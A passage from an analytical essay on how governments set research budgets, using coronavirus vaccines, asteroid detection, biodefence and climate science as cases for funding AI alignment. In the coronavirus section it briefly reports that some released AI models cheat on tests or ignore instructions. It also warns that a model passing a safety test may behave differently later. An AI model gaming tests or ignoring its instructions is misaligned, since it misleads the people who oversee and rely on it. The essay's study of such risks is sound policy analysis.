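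The other, more ambitious project was to develop one vaccine against the whole group of viruses that includes SARS and MERS. Three leading vaccine researchers asked NIAID to fund it in 2017. Reviewers called the plan "outstanding" but gave it a low priority score, which ended its chances of funding. According to United for Medical Research's *Vaccines that can protect against many coronaviruses could prevent another pandemic*, they wrote that the significance of such a vaccine "may not be high".

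The reviewers used one score to judge both the quality of the science and the likelihood of a coronavirus pandemic. They were well placed to judge the science but no better placed than anyone else to judge the chance of a pandemic, and the proposal failed because of that second judgement. If NIAID had first set aside a sum for coronaviruses and then asked reviewers for the best projects, an outstanding plan would have had a good chance of being funded. An alignment proposal that competes with the rest of computer science risks being rejected in the same way.

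Still, the rejected grant would probably not have produced a vaccine in time. Funders spent roughly $470 million on broad coronavirus vaccines between 2020 and 2025, and in 2026 researchers were still calling for one. Three laboratories with an ordinary grant would have been unlikely to develop one in under three years.

### What each method would have allowed in 2019

On realized burden, NIH was spending too much on coronaviruses. SARS and MERS had killed no one in the United States, so a strict count of American deaths gives a budget of zero. Suppose instead that a generous official counted every SARS and MERS death in the world as if it were American. That is about 100 deaths a year, or 3,000 DALYs at 30 per death. At the flat rate of $313 per DALY used earlier for AI, the budget would be $0.9 million a year. NIH was spending about 40 times as much. (The coronaviruses that cause colds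 would add something to the count.)

Expected burden gives larger budgets, but their size depends on what the official could have known. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, new coronaviruses cause 890,000 deaths a year, but those simulations came after COVID-19. The best-known estimate available in 2019, by Fan and colleagues, covered only influenza. An official in 2019 could still have seen from the record that a dangerous new coronavirus appeared about once a decade. If one in ten of these became a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the yearly chance of such a pandemic would be 1% and the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, about 4,300 of them American.

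| Basis for the count | American DALYs a year | Budget at the flat rate | Budget on the line fitted to NIH spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual American deaths from SARS and MERS | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| All SARS and MERS deaths, treated as American | 3,000 | $0.9 million | $12 million |
| A 1% yearly chance of 10 million deaths | 130,000 | $40 million | $96 million |
| The simulations made after COVID-19 | 850,000 | $270 million | $270 million |

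The third row counts against the claim of underfunding, because an official who used a reasonable guess and the flat rate would have arrived at about $40 million a year, which is what NIH was spending. The case for underfunding is much stronger if the official should have put the chance at 3% or more, and there were grounds for such an estimate. In 2013 a team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology reported a bat virus that could already enter human cells through the same receptor as SARS. Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina later found that the spike of another bat virus could do the same.

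Head and colleagues argue that DALYs are the wrong measure for outbreak diseases, since their danger lies in how far they might spread. Across all the infections they studied, funding correlated only weakly with burden (0.30), and they found little sign that pandemic risk guided it either. WHO had put SARS and MERS on its priority list, as a portfolio method would. But funders could have said that $41 million a year was the protected minimum such a list implies, and the method provides no way to show that this was too little.

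### Would more money have changed the outcome?

The speed of the vaccines is the best evidence that earlier research mattered. A coronavirus enters cells using its spike, a protein that changes shape in the process. Antibodies work best against the shape the spike has before it changes. In 2017, American researchers working on MERS published a way to lock the spike in that shape by changing two of its building blocks. NIAID and the company Moderna were already working on a MERS vaccine made of mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make the spike. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, NIAID and Moderna could apply a method they already knew to the new spike. The first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later.

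Spending after SARS helped in other places too. It built up the Chinese laboratories that sequenced the COVID-19 virus so quickly. One of the six trials under way in 2019 tested a University of Oxford MERS vaccine, whose design became the basis of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

These successes show that coronavirus research was valuable, but they are weaker evidence that more of it would have helped. Researchers developed the locked spike on the small budget that existed. Most work on mRNA happened outside coronavirus research, so a larger coronavirus budget might not have sped it up. About three quarters of American COVID-19 deaths came after vaccinations began in December 2020, when the obstacles to vaccination were first the supply of doses and later people's willingness to take them.

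Drugs are a better example of what extra money might have bought. During the SARS outbreak, Pfizer designed a compound that blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself, then shelved it when the disease disappeared. In 2020 the company went back to it and developed an oral version, Paxlovid, which cut hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90% among unvaccinated patients at high risk. American regulators authorized it in December 2021, after about 800,000 Americans had died of COVID-19. A public funder could have paid to develop the pill and test its safety between the two outbreaks, and doctors could then have tested it on COVID-19 patients in the spring of 2020.

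Baric and Mark Denison of Vanderbilt University also kept their NIH funding for a project that did less well. They showed that remdesivir, an existing antiviral, worked against coronaviruses. It became the first drug that American regulators fully approved for COVID-19, but large trials found at most a small effect on deaths.

Surveillance has the weakest record. The American government's Predict programme looked for dangerous animal viruses in 31 countries, including China, for about ten years. According to Undark, its funding ended in September 2019, a few months before the pandemic. Ten years of searching had not found the virus, so a few more months probably would not have either, though some scientists see the end of funding as a missed chance. Researchers had also published clear warnings about bat viruses, including one in 2007 that called them a "time bomb", but few governments acted.

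Some of the research was dangerous. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and one possibility is an accident at a laboratory that collected or altered bat viruses. If that happened, more money for such work would have made the pandemic more likely. A funder can reduce this problem by paying for vaccines and drugs instead of virus collection, but only if it knows in advance which research carries the risk.

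### The return, with and without hindsight

Paul Barnsley, an economist at the think tank Policy Cures Research, told Research Professional News in 2020 that any investment against pandemics "will pay for itself hundreds of times over". A rough calculation shows how such a figure can arise and how much it depends on hindsight.

Suppose the United States had spent an extra $200 million a year on coronaviruses from 2004 to 2019, five times what NIH was spending already. The total is $3.2 billion. Suppose also that this had brought vaccination forward by one month. American deaths fell from about 3,300 a day in January 2021 to 600 a day in May. If vaccines caused half of that fall, having it a month earlier would have saved

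(3,300 − 600) × ½ × 30 ≈ 40,000 lives

At $10 million a life, that is worth $400 billion, or 125 times the cost. The month is a guess, but the research would have paid for itself even if it had saved only 320 people.

In 2004, however, nobody knew that a coronavirus pandemic was coming. If the chance of one was 1% each year, the chance of at least one in 16 years was about 15%. Nobody knew which kind of virus to prepare for either, so a cautious government might have spent the same amount on each of the 28 virus families that WHO later reviewed. The pandemic simulations imply about a 50% chance over 16 years of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people.

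| What the funder knows | Extra spending | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 is coming | $3.2 billion | $400 billion | $125 |
| A 15% chance of a coronavirus pandemic | $3.2 billion | $60 billion | $19 |
| A 50% chance of a pandemic, family unknown | $90 billion | $200 billion | $2.20 |

Even the last row passes a cost-benefit test, although it excludes everyone outside the United States and all economic damage. A government would also not need to spend so much on every virus family, since some are much less likely to cause a pandemic and some tools work against many viruses. But most of the very high return is gone by the last row, which would fail the test if the research had gained a week instead of a month.

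Coronavirus research was therefore probably underfunded. Cheap and obvious next steps, such as safety trials for a SARS vaccine or drug, went without money for over a decade. The size of the COVID-19 disaster is much weaker evidence of underfunding.

### The same spike again

By May 2020, Congress had given NIH more than $3.59 billion in emergency coronavirus money (Congressional Research Service, 2020), about five times what NIH had spent on coronaviruses in the previous 17 years. Funders around the world have since committed at least $19.3 billion, according to *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*.

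Grants for coronavirus vaccine research have already collapsed. Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, tracked public and charitable grants worth $6.7 billion. The yearly totals below are calculated from the shares they report, with each grant counted in the year it started.

| Year | Coronavirus vaccine grants worldwide |
|---|---|
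| 2020 | $3.4 billion |
| 2021 | about $2.1 billion |
| 2022 | about $500 million |
| 2023 | about $500 million |
| 2024 | about $110 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |

The United States contributed about $6 million in 2025, none of it for broad vaccines. Funding actually fell more steeply than the figures show, because they don't account for grants the government cancelled after awarding them. In March 2025, for example, NIH ended a $67 million grant for antiviral drugs three years after it began (Walsh 2025, *A Conversation with Sumit Chanda, Antiviral Drug Discovery Scientist*). Funding is unlikely to recover quickly because NIAID shifted its focus towards current illness in 2026.

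Some decline in funding was sensible, because existing vaccines still protect most people from severe disease and manufacturers have shown they can update an mRNA vaccine quickly. A stockpile made in advance is therefore worth less than it was. But Fleming and colleagues cite a modelling study in which a stockpile of a broad vaccine would have prevented millions of COVID-19 deaths. The value of the next vaccine is unlikely to have fallen by 99% in five years.

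### What carries over to AI

A funder who waits for harm will probably repeat this pattern with AI. An accident would quickly bring in money and new researchers, but both would leave if the next few years passed without another. The coronavirus record suggests that a smaller sum promised for ten years could do more than a large one that lasts for two, because scientists need to know they can stay in the field.

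The estimate of what earlier coronavirus research could have achieved does not carry over to alignment. SARS and MERS had shown which family of viruses to study, and the new virus was so similar to its relatives that a change developed for the MERS spike protein also worked on the new virus's spike. Vaccines were a familiar kind of remedy, and a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could show within months whether one worked. Alignment researchers have no earlier catastrophe to learn from, no remedy with that kind of record, and no agreed test that would show a method is safe for systems more capable than people. Extra money for alignment research is therefore a riskier investment than extra money for coronavirus research was in 2010.

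Delaying AI alignment research would also be riskier than delaying coronavirus research was, because after an AI catastrophe it might be too late for new funding to help. The emergency money of 2020 came late but still saved a great many lives, because COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected and the pandemic went on for years.

Alignment researchers have one advantage over SARS researchers, who ran out of patients in 2004. Developers release new models every few months, and some of these cheat on tests or ignore instructions, so there is always something to study. But lessons from these models may not transfer to much more capable ones as reliably as lessons from MERS transferred to COVID-19.

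## Asteroid detection: a programme shaped by expected deaths

In fiscal year 2024 NASA had $297 million to protect the Earth from asteroids. A funder who counted past deaths would have provided nothing, because asteroids have caused no significant loss of life in recorded history. The government's scientific advisers instead estimated how many people asteroids kill on average over very long periods, and used the estimate to decide which asteroids astronomers should look for. It had much less influence on the size of the budget.

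### Frequency times deaths

The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates an average annual loss, as the pandemic studies did, by multiplying the frequency of impacts of each size by the deaths from one impact and adding up the results. Scientists can work out the frequency by counting asteroids. About 940 near-Earth asteroids are wider than 1 km, and each has on average a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year:

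940 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1 in 660,000 per year

The council rounds this to one impact every 700,000 years.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 200 years | Explosion in the air |
| 50 m | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 300 m | 100,000 years | Continental |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | Possible global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

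The number of deaths is harder to estimate. About three quarters of impacts would kill nobody, because they would hit the ocean or empty land. But a large enough asteroid could start fires and darken the sky, causing famine far from the impact. The council assumed that the smallest asteroid able to do this is 1.5 km wide and would kill 10% of the world's population, and that one wider than 10 km would kill everyone.

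If an asteroid able to kill a tenth of 6.8 billion people hits once every 700,000 years, it causes an average of about 970 deaths a year. A 50-metre asteroid hits 350 times as often, but it would have to kill nearly 2 million people each time to match that average. Large asteroids therefore accounted for most of the expected deaths, and in 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 1 km within ten years.

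### How a search lowers the estimate

By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85% of these asteroids, and none had a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century. The council's estimate of expected deaths fell from more than 1,000 a year to 91.

Searching for asteroids lowers the estimated risk of a collision without changing any asteroid's path. The council compares it to looking both ways before crossing a street. Until astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they have to give it the average chance of hitting the Earth. Once they have ruled out a collision, they can leave it out of the estimate. With 85% of the 940 ruled out, 141 remain, and the chance that one of them hits falls to about 1 in 4.4 million a year. Expected deaths fall even further, because the biggest asteroids are the easiest to find and would kill the most people.

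If the search had instead found an asteroid heading for the Earth, the estimated number of deaths would have jumped. A search lowers the expected number of deaths, averaged over everything it might find, only if people can act on a warning, for example by deflecting the asteroid or evacuating the area. Before the search, a funder who trusted deflection could have valued the search at up to 900 lives a year, although it ended up finding nothing to deflect.

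The estimates also fell because scientists changed their assumptions. Open Philanthropy (2013) found that an early figure of 3,000 deaths a year had dropped to about 1,000 partly because scientists now thought there were fewer large asteroids. In 2012 Alan Harris, the astronomer whose calculations the council had used, put the remaining toll at 64 a year, down from 250 before the searches began. The search removed most of the estimated risk, but 250 is only about a quarter of the council's starting estimate.

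### Why 140 metres?

In 2003, scientists advising NASA based the next search target on the risk they expected to remain after the first search. Among asteroids smaller than 1 km, they estimated that expected deaths were highest for those around 300 to 400 metres wide, with tsunamis accounting for many of those deaths. They recommended finding 90% of all near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which would remove much of the remaining risk. Congress made this goal law in 2005, with a deadline of 2020.

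By 2010 the council suspected that earlier work had exaggerated the danger from tsunamis and underestimated the damage from small asteroids that explode in the air. This was a reason to search for asteroids as small as 50 metres across. The council decided that this should not come at the expense of the 140-metre search, but wanted scientists to keep reassessing the threat.

### Asteroids beside other causes of death

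The council compared its estimate with the yearly toll from other causes:

| Cause | Expected deaths a year worldwide |
|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 |
| Asteroids | 91 |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 |
| Air pollution | 2,000,000 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2,100,000 |
| Tobacco | 5,000,000 |

The council acknowledged that these numbers are of different kinds. The shark figure comes from reported deaths, while the asteroid figure is an expected number of deaths.

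A draft of the table also had a row for climate change, with the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year, but the steering committee removed it. Mark Boslough, a member of the panel on preventing impacts, objected. He wrote in *Minority Opinion* (2010) that the committee feared a debate about climate would distract readers and thought the number irrelevant to asteroids. In its published note, the committee also said it didn't think a reliable estimate was available.

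Boslough replied that scientists shouldn't remove data to avoid controversy, and that climate change was the most relevant comparison in the table. About half of the 91 expected deaths come from impacts big enough to cause a global catastrophe, and those would kill people mainly by changing the climate.

Boslough also considered 91 an upper bound. The best estimate of the size needed for a global catastrophe was 3 km, and astronomers had already found every near-Earth asteroid that large. With that threshold, the chance of a global catastrophe from an asteroid this century was zero, excluding comets from the far solar system. With the council's more cautious threshold of 1.5 km, about 30 dangerous asteroids remained undiscovered and the chance was 0.0005%.

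The objection was sound. Half of the committee's own asteroid estimate depended on a guess about what would make harvests fail worldwide, so the committee had little reason to exclude the climate figure as unreliable.

### What raised the budget

Congress ordered the 140-metre search in 2005 but provided no money for it. For the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on finding asteroids, which was less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). The amounts below for years up to 2019 come from Dreier, and the last is from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*.

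| Fiscal year | NASA's budget for asteroid defence | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searching with telescopes on the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A larger search, also meant to find places for astronauts to visit |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | The same, and finding an asteroid to move into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | Mostly a test of deflection |
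| 2024 | $297 million | Mostly a space telescope |

The budget grew 80-fold while the estimated number of deaths was falling, so the estimate can't have driven the increase. The council's report gave NASA a scientific case for more money, but Dreier thinks two early jumps owed much to human spaceflight. The Obama administration had cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and wanted to send them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. Congress began funding the later deflection test, DART, before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier attributes this to the interests of Maryland, where the laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary mission lined up.

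Visible events have helped to create mandates. In 1994, when pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, Congress asked for a survey of the largest near-Earth objects. *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, published by The Planetary Society, the advocacy group that employs Dreier, sums up the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The White House had already settled on doubling the budget in 2014 when a meteor injured many people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, so the meteor does not explain the increase. More recently, asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly appeared to have a notable chance of hitting the Earth. A House committee then held a hearing on planetary defence, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*.

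Most of the money now goes to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find asteroids as small as 140 metres across. NASA officials predicted in 2019 that it would meet the detection goal 15 years sooner than ground-based telescopes could. The estimate of expected deaths helped to set that goal, so it indirectly affected spending.

Advocates have also defended the telescope. For fiscal year 2023, the White House requested only about $50 million of the $170 million the telescope needed. The National Space Society and The Planetary Society wrote a joint letter to Congress, and a House committee restored some of the money. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, reports that the telescope got $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested. A large project is easier to protect once it is nearly finished. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*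 notes that the administration kept money for missions close to launch while cutting research across the board.

NASA was still building the telescope in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). A House committee has proposed $283.7 million for it in fiscal year 2027 (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). That budget was still going through Congress in mid-November (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

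### Three million dollars per expected death

NASA's 2024 asteroid budget comes to about $3.3 million for each of the 91 expected deaths. The flat NIH rate of $313 per DALY comes to about $12,500 for a death that comes 40 years early. Asteroids therefore get about 260 times as much money per expected death as the average disease on the NIH list.

Funding AI research at the asteroid rate would be impossible. A 0.01% yearly chance of extinction means 820,000 expected deaths a year, so the budget would be

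820,000 × $3.3 million ≈ $2.7 trillion a year

This is nearly 9% of American GDP. Applying the same rate to influenza pandemics would give more than $2.3 trillion, even on the lower estimate of their death toll, so the absurd result has little to do with AI. Spending per expected death is so high for asteroids because a space telescope costs about the same whether asteroids kill 91 people a year or 9,000. If the telescope succeeded and expected deaths fell to 33 a year, the same budget would amount to even more, $9 million per expected death.

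The cost of each death prevented is a better guide. Harris estimated in 2012 that another 16 years of searching would cost roughly $1 billion and lower the toll from 64 deaths a year to 33, which is about $2 million per death avoided. Harris thought this expensive as insurance, and said "the hazard stuff might sell the program" although the program's real value was scientific. But American agencies would pay far more, $10 million, to prevent one expected death.

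Harris's figure also leaves out the benefits after the 16 years. If the toll stayed 31 deaths a year lower for a century, the cost would be about $320,000 per death prevented. But only about 4% of the people saved would be Americans. A government that counted only American lives would pay about $8 million for each, even over the full century, so the search would only just pass. These figures hold only if deflection works and costs nothing extra.

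The asteroid budget is still useful for testing whether officials are consistent. An alignment programme costing $300 million a year would match the asteroid budget's spending per expected death if AI caused 91 expected deaths a year, which requires only a 1 in 90 million yearly chance of extinction. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project estimated a chance about 1,400 times higher. An official who supports the asteroid budget therefore can't reject that alignment programme just because extinction from AI is unlikely, but could still doubt that the research would work.

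### Measured frequencies and a known remedy

Astronomers have much better evidence about how often asteroids hit the Earth than anyone has about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of 5 million asteroids for 150 years and found that three hit the Earth. For the 22,800 real asteroids thought to be at least 140 metres wide, that rate implies about one impact every 11,000 years. One simulated impact more or fewer would have changed the result by a third. But they compare eight estimates made since 1941, including their own, and seven fall between one impact every 10,000 years and one every 100,000. They conclude that the undiscovered asteroids probably follow orbits like those of the known ones, although objects from outside the solar system may be an exception.

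The number of people an impact would kill is much less certain. A 2004 review put the expected toll remaining after the first search at 155 deaths a year, with a range from 36 to 813. The range was wide mostly because scientists didn't know how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For extinction from AI, the uncertainty is about the probability rather than the death toll.

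NASA has also shown that deflection can work. In 2022 the DART spacecraft hit an asteroid's moon, which was about 150 metres wide, and changed its orbital period by 33 minutes. With years or decades of warning, a similar push could probably make an asteroid of that size miss the Earth.

A funder can also see how much of the work is left. By recent estimates, astronomers have found 38% to 55% of the asteroids covered by the 140-metre goal. NASA expected its spending on asteroid defence to fall to $81 million in 2028, once it had paid for most of the telescope.

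Alignment researchers can't yet rule out dangers one at a time like this. An asteroid that poses no threat for the next century will stay on its predicted course, but an AI model that passes a safety test may behave differently later, and developers keep building new models.

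## Biodefence and climate: research funded ahead of most of the harm

Nobody can work out how often terrorists will release a disease in the way astronomers can work out how often asteroids strike. The US government still raised its spending on biodefence research from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion after the anthrax letters of 2001. It had set up a large climate research programme in 1990, when nobody had yet attributed a death to global warming. It funded both programmes before most of the harm they were meant to prevent, but for very different reasons.

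### Five deaths and a billion dollars

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the Justice Department. NIAID's biodefence budget was $42 million in fiscal year 2001. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) reports that it rose to $187 million in 2002, $1.2 billion in 2003 and $1.6 billion in 2004. At the flat rate of $313 per DALY, five deaths a year would have justified about $63,000.

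Expected burden could have justified far more spending, but officials had no estimate of it when they committed the money. The Department of Homeland Security sent the White House its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, according to CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019). The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) identified mathematical and statistical mistakes in that assessment that had corrupted the results, and raised basic questions about how to model terrorists' behaviour. Their behaviour is hard to model because they can respond to defences, for example by choosing plague if a government has bought enough anthrax vaccine.

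An older calculation gives a rough idea of how likely an attack had to be for the research to be worth its cost. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) compared preparation to buying insurance and estimated that an anthrax cloud over a suburb would cost $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. If such an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss was $262 million a year, far less than NIAID was spending by 2004. At that level of spending, the research had to prevent the equivalent of one such attack every 16 years to pay for itself, though it also covered other germs and some natural diseases. Kaufmann and colleagues thought quick preventive treatment after an attack would reduce losses most, and that depends more on stockpiles and clinics than on new research.

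### Ranking germs by how bad an attack would be

Experts had begun to rank the threats two years before the letters. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranked them. At a meeting in June 1999, specialists in infectious disease, intelligence and law enforcement picked the germs and toxins they considered most dangerous to civilians. CDC staff then scored each one and put it in category A, B or C, with A the highest priority. The table gives five of the scores.

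| Disease | Illness | Death | Ease of production and distribution | Spread between people | Public fear | Special preparation needed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | + | ++ | + | +++ | +++ | +++ | A |
| Anthrax | ++ | +++ | +++ | 0 | +++ | +++ | A |
| Tularaemia | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | + | +++ | A |
| Glanders | ++ | +++ | ++ | 0 | 0 | ++ | B |
| Cholera | + | + | ++ | +/− | +++ | + | B |

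The experts scored each germ without considering how likely terrorists were to use it, because they had no information about that. As with WHO's Disease X, a threat could reach the top of the list without anyone estimating its probability. The experts also left genetically engineered germs out of the ranking, because nobody could predict what they would be like or how to prepare for them.

Public fear affected the ranking. Tularaemia is in category A and glanders in category B, although glanders scored higher for deaths and the same for illness and spread. Tularaemia scored higher only for fear and for the special preparation it needed. Fear is a defensible criterion because panic itself does harm, but using it favours germs that people have heard of.

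The preparation score brought the ranking a little closer to the returns method. Rotz and colleagues expected smallpox to drop in the ranking once the country had enough vaccine, because further preparation would then achieve less. But the CDC had designed the categories for planning stockpiles, surveillance and diagnosis, and they did not reflect whether scientists had good ideas for research on a germ. NIAID still built its research agendas around the categories, so a list made before the attacks helped to direct billions of dollars afterwards.

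### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the director of NIH that biodefence was drawing money and people away from more important work. They compared grants from 1996–2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. The last column adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change | Change at an equal length |
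|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microorganisms unrelated to biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Disease-causing microorganisms unrelated to biodefence | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Richard Ebright, the Rutgers University professor who helped organize the letter, told Miller of *The Scientist* that the imbalance made the next breakthroughs in microbiology more likely to come from other countries. Carol Gross, who studied *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, still had grants but said it was "very, very difficult for young people entering the field" (UCSF (2005)).

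NIAID replied that the biodefence money was additional and would have gone to another agency if NIH had not received it. NIAID also objected that the microbiologists had looked at grants from only four review panels, and had searched a database for words such as "plague" that appear in many grants on other subjects.

The budget figures mostly support NIAID. Its spending outside biodefence grew by 52% from 2000 to 2005, about as fast as NIH's as a whole. It funded 3,242 research grants outside biodefence in 2001 and expected to fund 3,280 in 2005, though this was down from 3,478 in 2003.

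The microbiologists were right that their own area had lost funding, but biodefence was probably not the main cause. Slides from NIH (2005) show that successful applications reviewed by the panels for microbial physiology and genetics fell from 119 in 2000 to 86 in 2004, and the success rate fell from 32% to 22%. Only 5 of the 33 lost awards were NIAID's, while 18 were from the institute that funds much of NIH's basic biology. NIH attributed the decline to the end of a period in which Congress had doubled the agency's budget.

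NIAID's claim that biodefence took nothing from other research was still too strong. In 2003 the White House wanted an improved anthrax vaccine, and Congress would not give NIH the money to buy it. Birmingham (2003) reports in *The growing pains of biodefense* that NIAID had to find $233 million over two years. Half of the first year's share came from AIDS and other research, and NIAID shortened new grants by six months. If the cost was split equally between the two years, other fields lost about $58 million in the first year, or 2.4% of their NIAID budget.

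New money also can't immediately create experienced scientists, so a microbiologist who moves to anthrax stops working on something else, even if no other field's budget falls. NIAID answered that researchers have always moved into new fields, and that much of what they learn about one bacterium applies to others. That is true, but we can't tell from the budget figures what those scientists would otherwise have discovered.

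### What the spending produced

The clearest success was against smallpox. In 2001 the United States had 90,000 doses of vaccine readily available. By 2005 it had more than 300 million. Fauci (2005), in *The NIH Biomedical Research Response to the Threat of Bioterrorism*, credited the increase to large purchases and to research on how small a dose would work. NIH was also helping to test a safer smallpox vaccine, which regulators licensed in 2019. American clinics gave more than a million doses of it in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease.

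The anthrax programme did less well. Fauci told Congress that the government had ordered 75 million doses of the improved vaccine, but the government cancelled the contract in 2006 after the manufacturer missed a clinical trial deadline. Regulators later approved three drugs that block anthrax toxins, and the government stockpiled them at an estimated cost of several hundred million dollars. *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax* questions how much they add to antibiotics. Almost nobody catches inhaled anthrax naturally, so doctors can't settle the question with an ordinary trial.

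The cost per research paper also rose. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, cites a study that compared the number of papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium without special security rules | 26 | 17 |

The extra money may have produced even fewer papers per million dollars than these averages. Suppose anthrax funding rose from $10 million to $100 million. At the rates in the table, the number of papers would rise from 170 to 300, so the additional $90 million would produce 130 papers, or 1.4 per million dollars. But papers are a poor measure of a programme meant to produce vaccines and drugs, and Morse notes that security rules, animal experiments and researchers' salaries may have added to the cost. New scientists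 entered the field, though many soon left.

*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that by the mid-2010s the United States had spent about $79 billion on civilian biodefence of all kinds, and that a programme to buy medical defences had added 11 new products to the national stockpile. The health department's preparedness office still estimates that medical defences will need $66.9 billion for 2025–2029, and expects to be $33.5 billion short (ASPR, 2026). It calculated the need "without regard to competing priorities", so the figure can't show whether the money would do more good there than elsewhere.

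No large attack has tested these defences. The best-supported benefits so far are against natural diseases. These benefits make the spending easier to defend than the anthrax record alone would, but they don't show that $1.6 billion a year was the right amount.

### More laboratories and more people with access

The spending also created risks. The number of registered laboratories with the second-highest level of containment, built to handle germs such as anthrax, rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO found that each agency had judged its own needs and none had assessed the combined risk. The problem remained in 2013, when GAO published *High-Containment Laboratories: Assessment of the Nation's Need Is Missing*.

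The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters, although he died before a trial could test the evidence. The number of people approved to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins rose from 8,335 in 2004 to 13,171 in 2012. If each of those 13,171 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, the total chance would be 1.3% a year. The true chance is unknown, and background checks should lower it, but a funder using expected returns would have to subtract the expected harm from such attacks from the benefits of the research.

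Accidents were more common than crimes. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories filed 639 reports of releases and none of theft, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. Eleven laboratory workers caught infections, none of them fatal.

### Climate research before the death toll

Climate scientists had no attack to point to, but they had a theory. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide. In its modern form the relationship is approximately

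eventual warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

Here C₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one, and S is the warming from a doubling. In 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put S at about 3°C, with a range from 1.5 to 4.5. The concentration was about 280 parts per million before industry and 354 in 1990, which gives

3 × log₂(354 ÷ 280) ≈ 1.0°C

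The panel's range gives between 0.5 and 1.5°C. Scientists were therefore unsure how bad the problem would be, but their uncertainty had limits.

They could also see the cause growing. In 1958, Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and it has risen almost every year since. Public funding was sometimes unreliable, and a budget cut in 1964 left a gap of about three months in the record.

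In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research, which gave politicians a single account of what most experts believed. Its first report, in 1990, said that the warming so far could still be natural, and that scientists would probably need at least another decade to be sure it was not. Congress passed the Global Change Research Act that November without waiting for them to be sure. The act set up a joint programme across government agencies and required regular national assessments. The agencies' combined budget for this work rose from roughly $660 million in fiscal year 1990 to $1.8 billion in 1995.

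Climate research also received funding for reasons besides the evidence. NASA wanted new satellites to observe the Earth, which took the largest share of the money. The hot, dry American summer of 1988 had put climate change in the news. Research appealed even to politicians who opposed limits on emissions, because funding it let them respond to the problem without making energy more expensive.

WHO produced its first global estimate of deaths from climate change in 2002. Nobody can find these deaths by reading death certificates, so researchers compared the climate of 2000 with that of 1961–1990 and estimated how much the difference had raised the risk of each disease. They attributed 2.4% of diarrhoea worldwide to climate change, for example. Diarrhoea killed about 2 million people that year, so that share comes to nearly 50,000 deaths. With malnutrition, malaria and floods, the total was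 about 150,000 deaths and 5.5 million DALYs. (This is the figure that the asteroid committee later removed from its table.)

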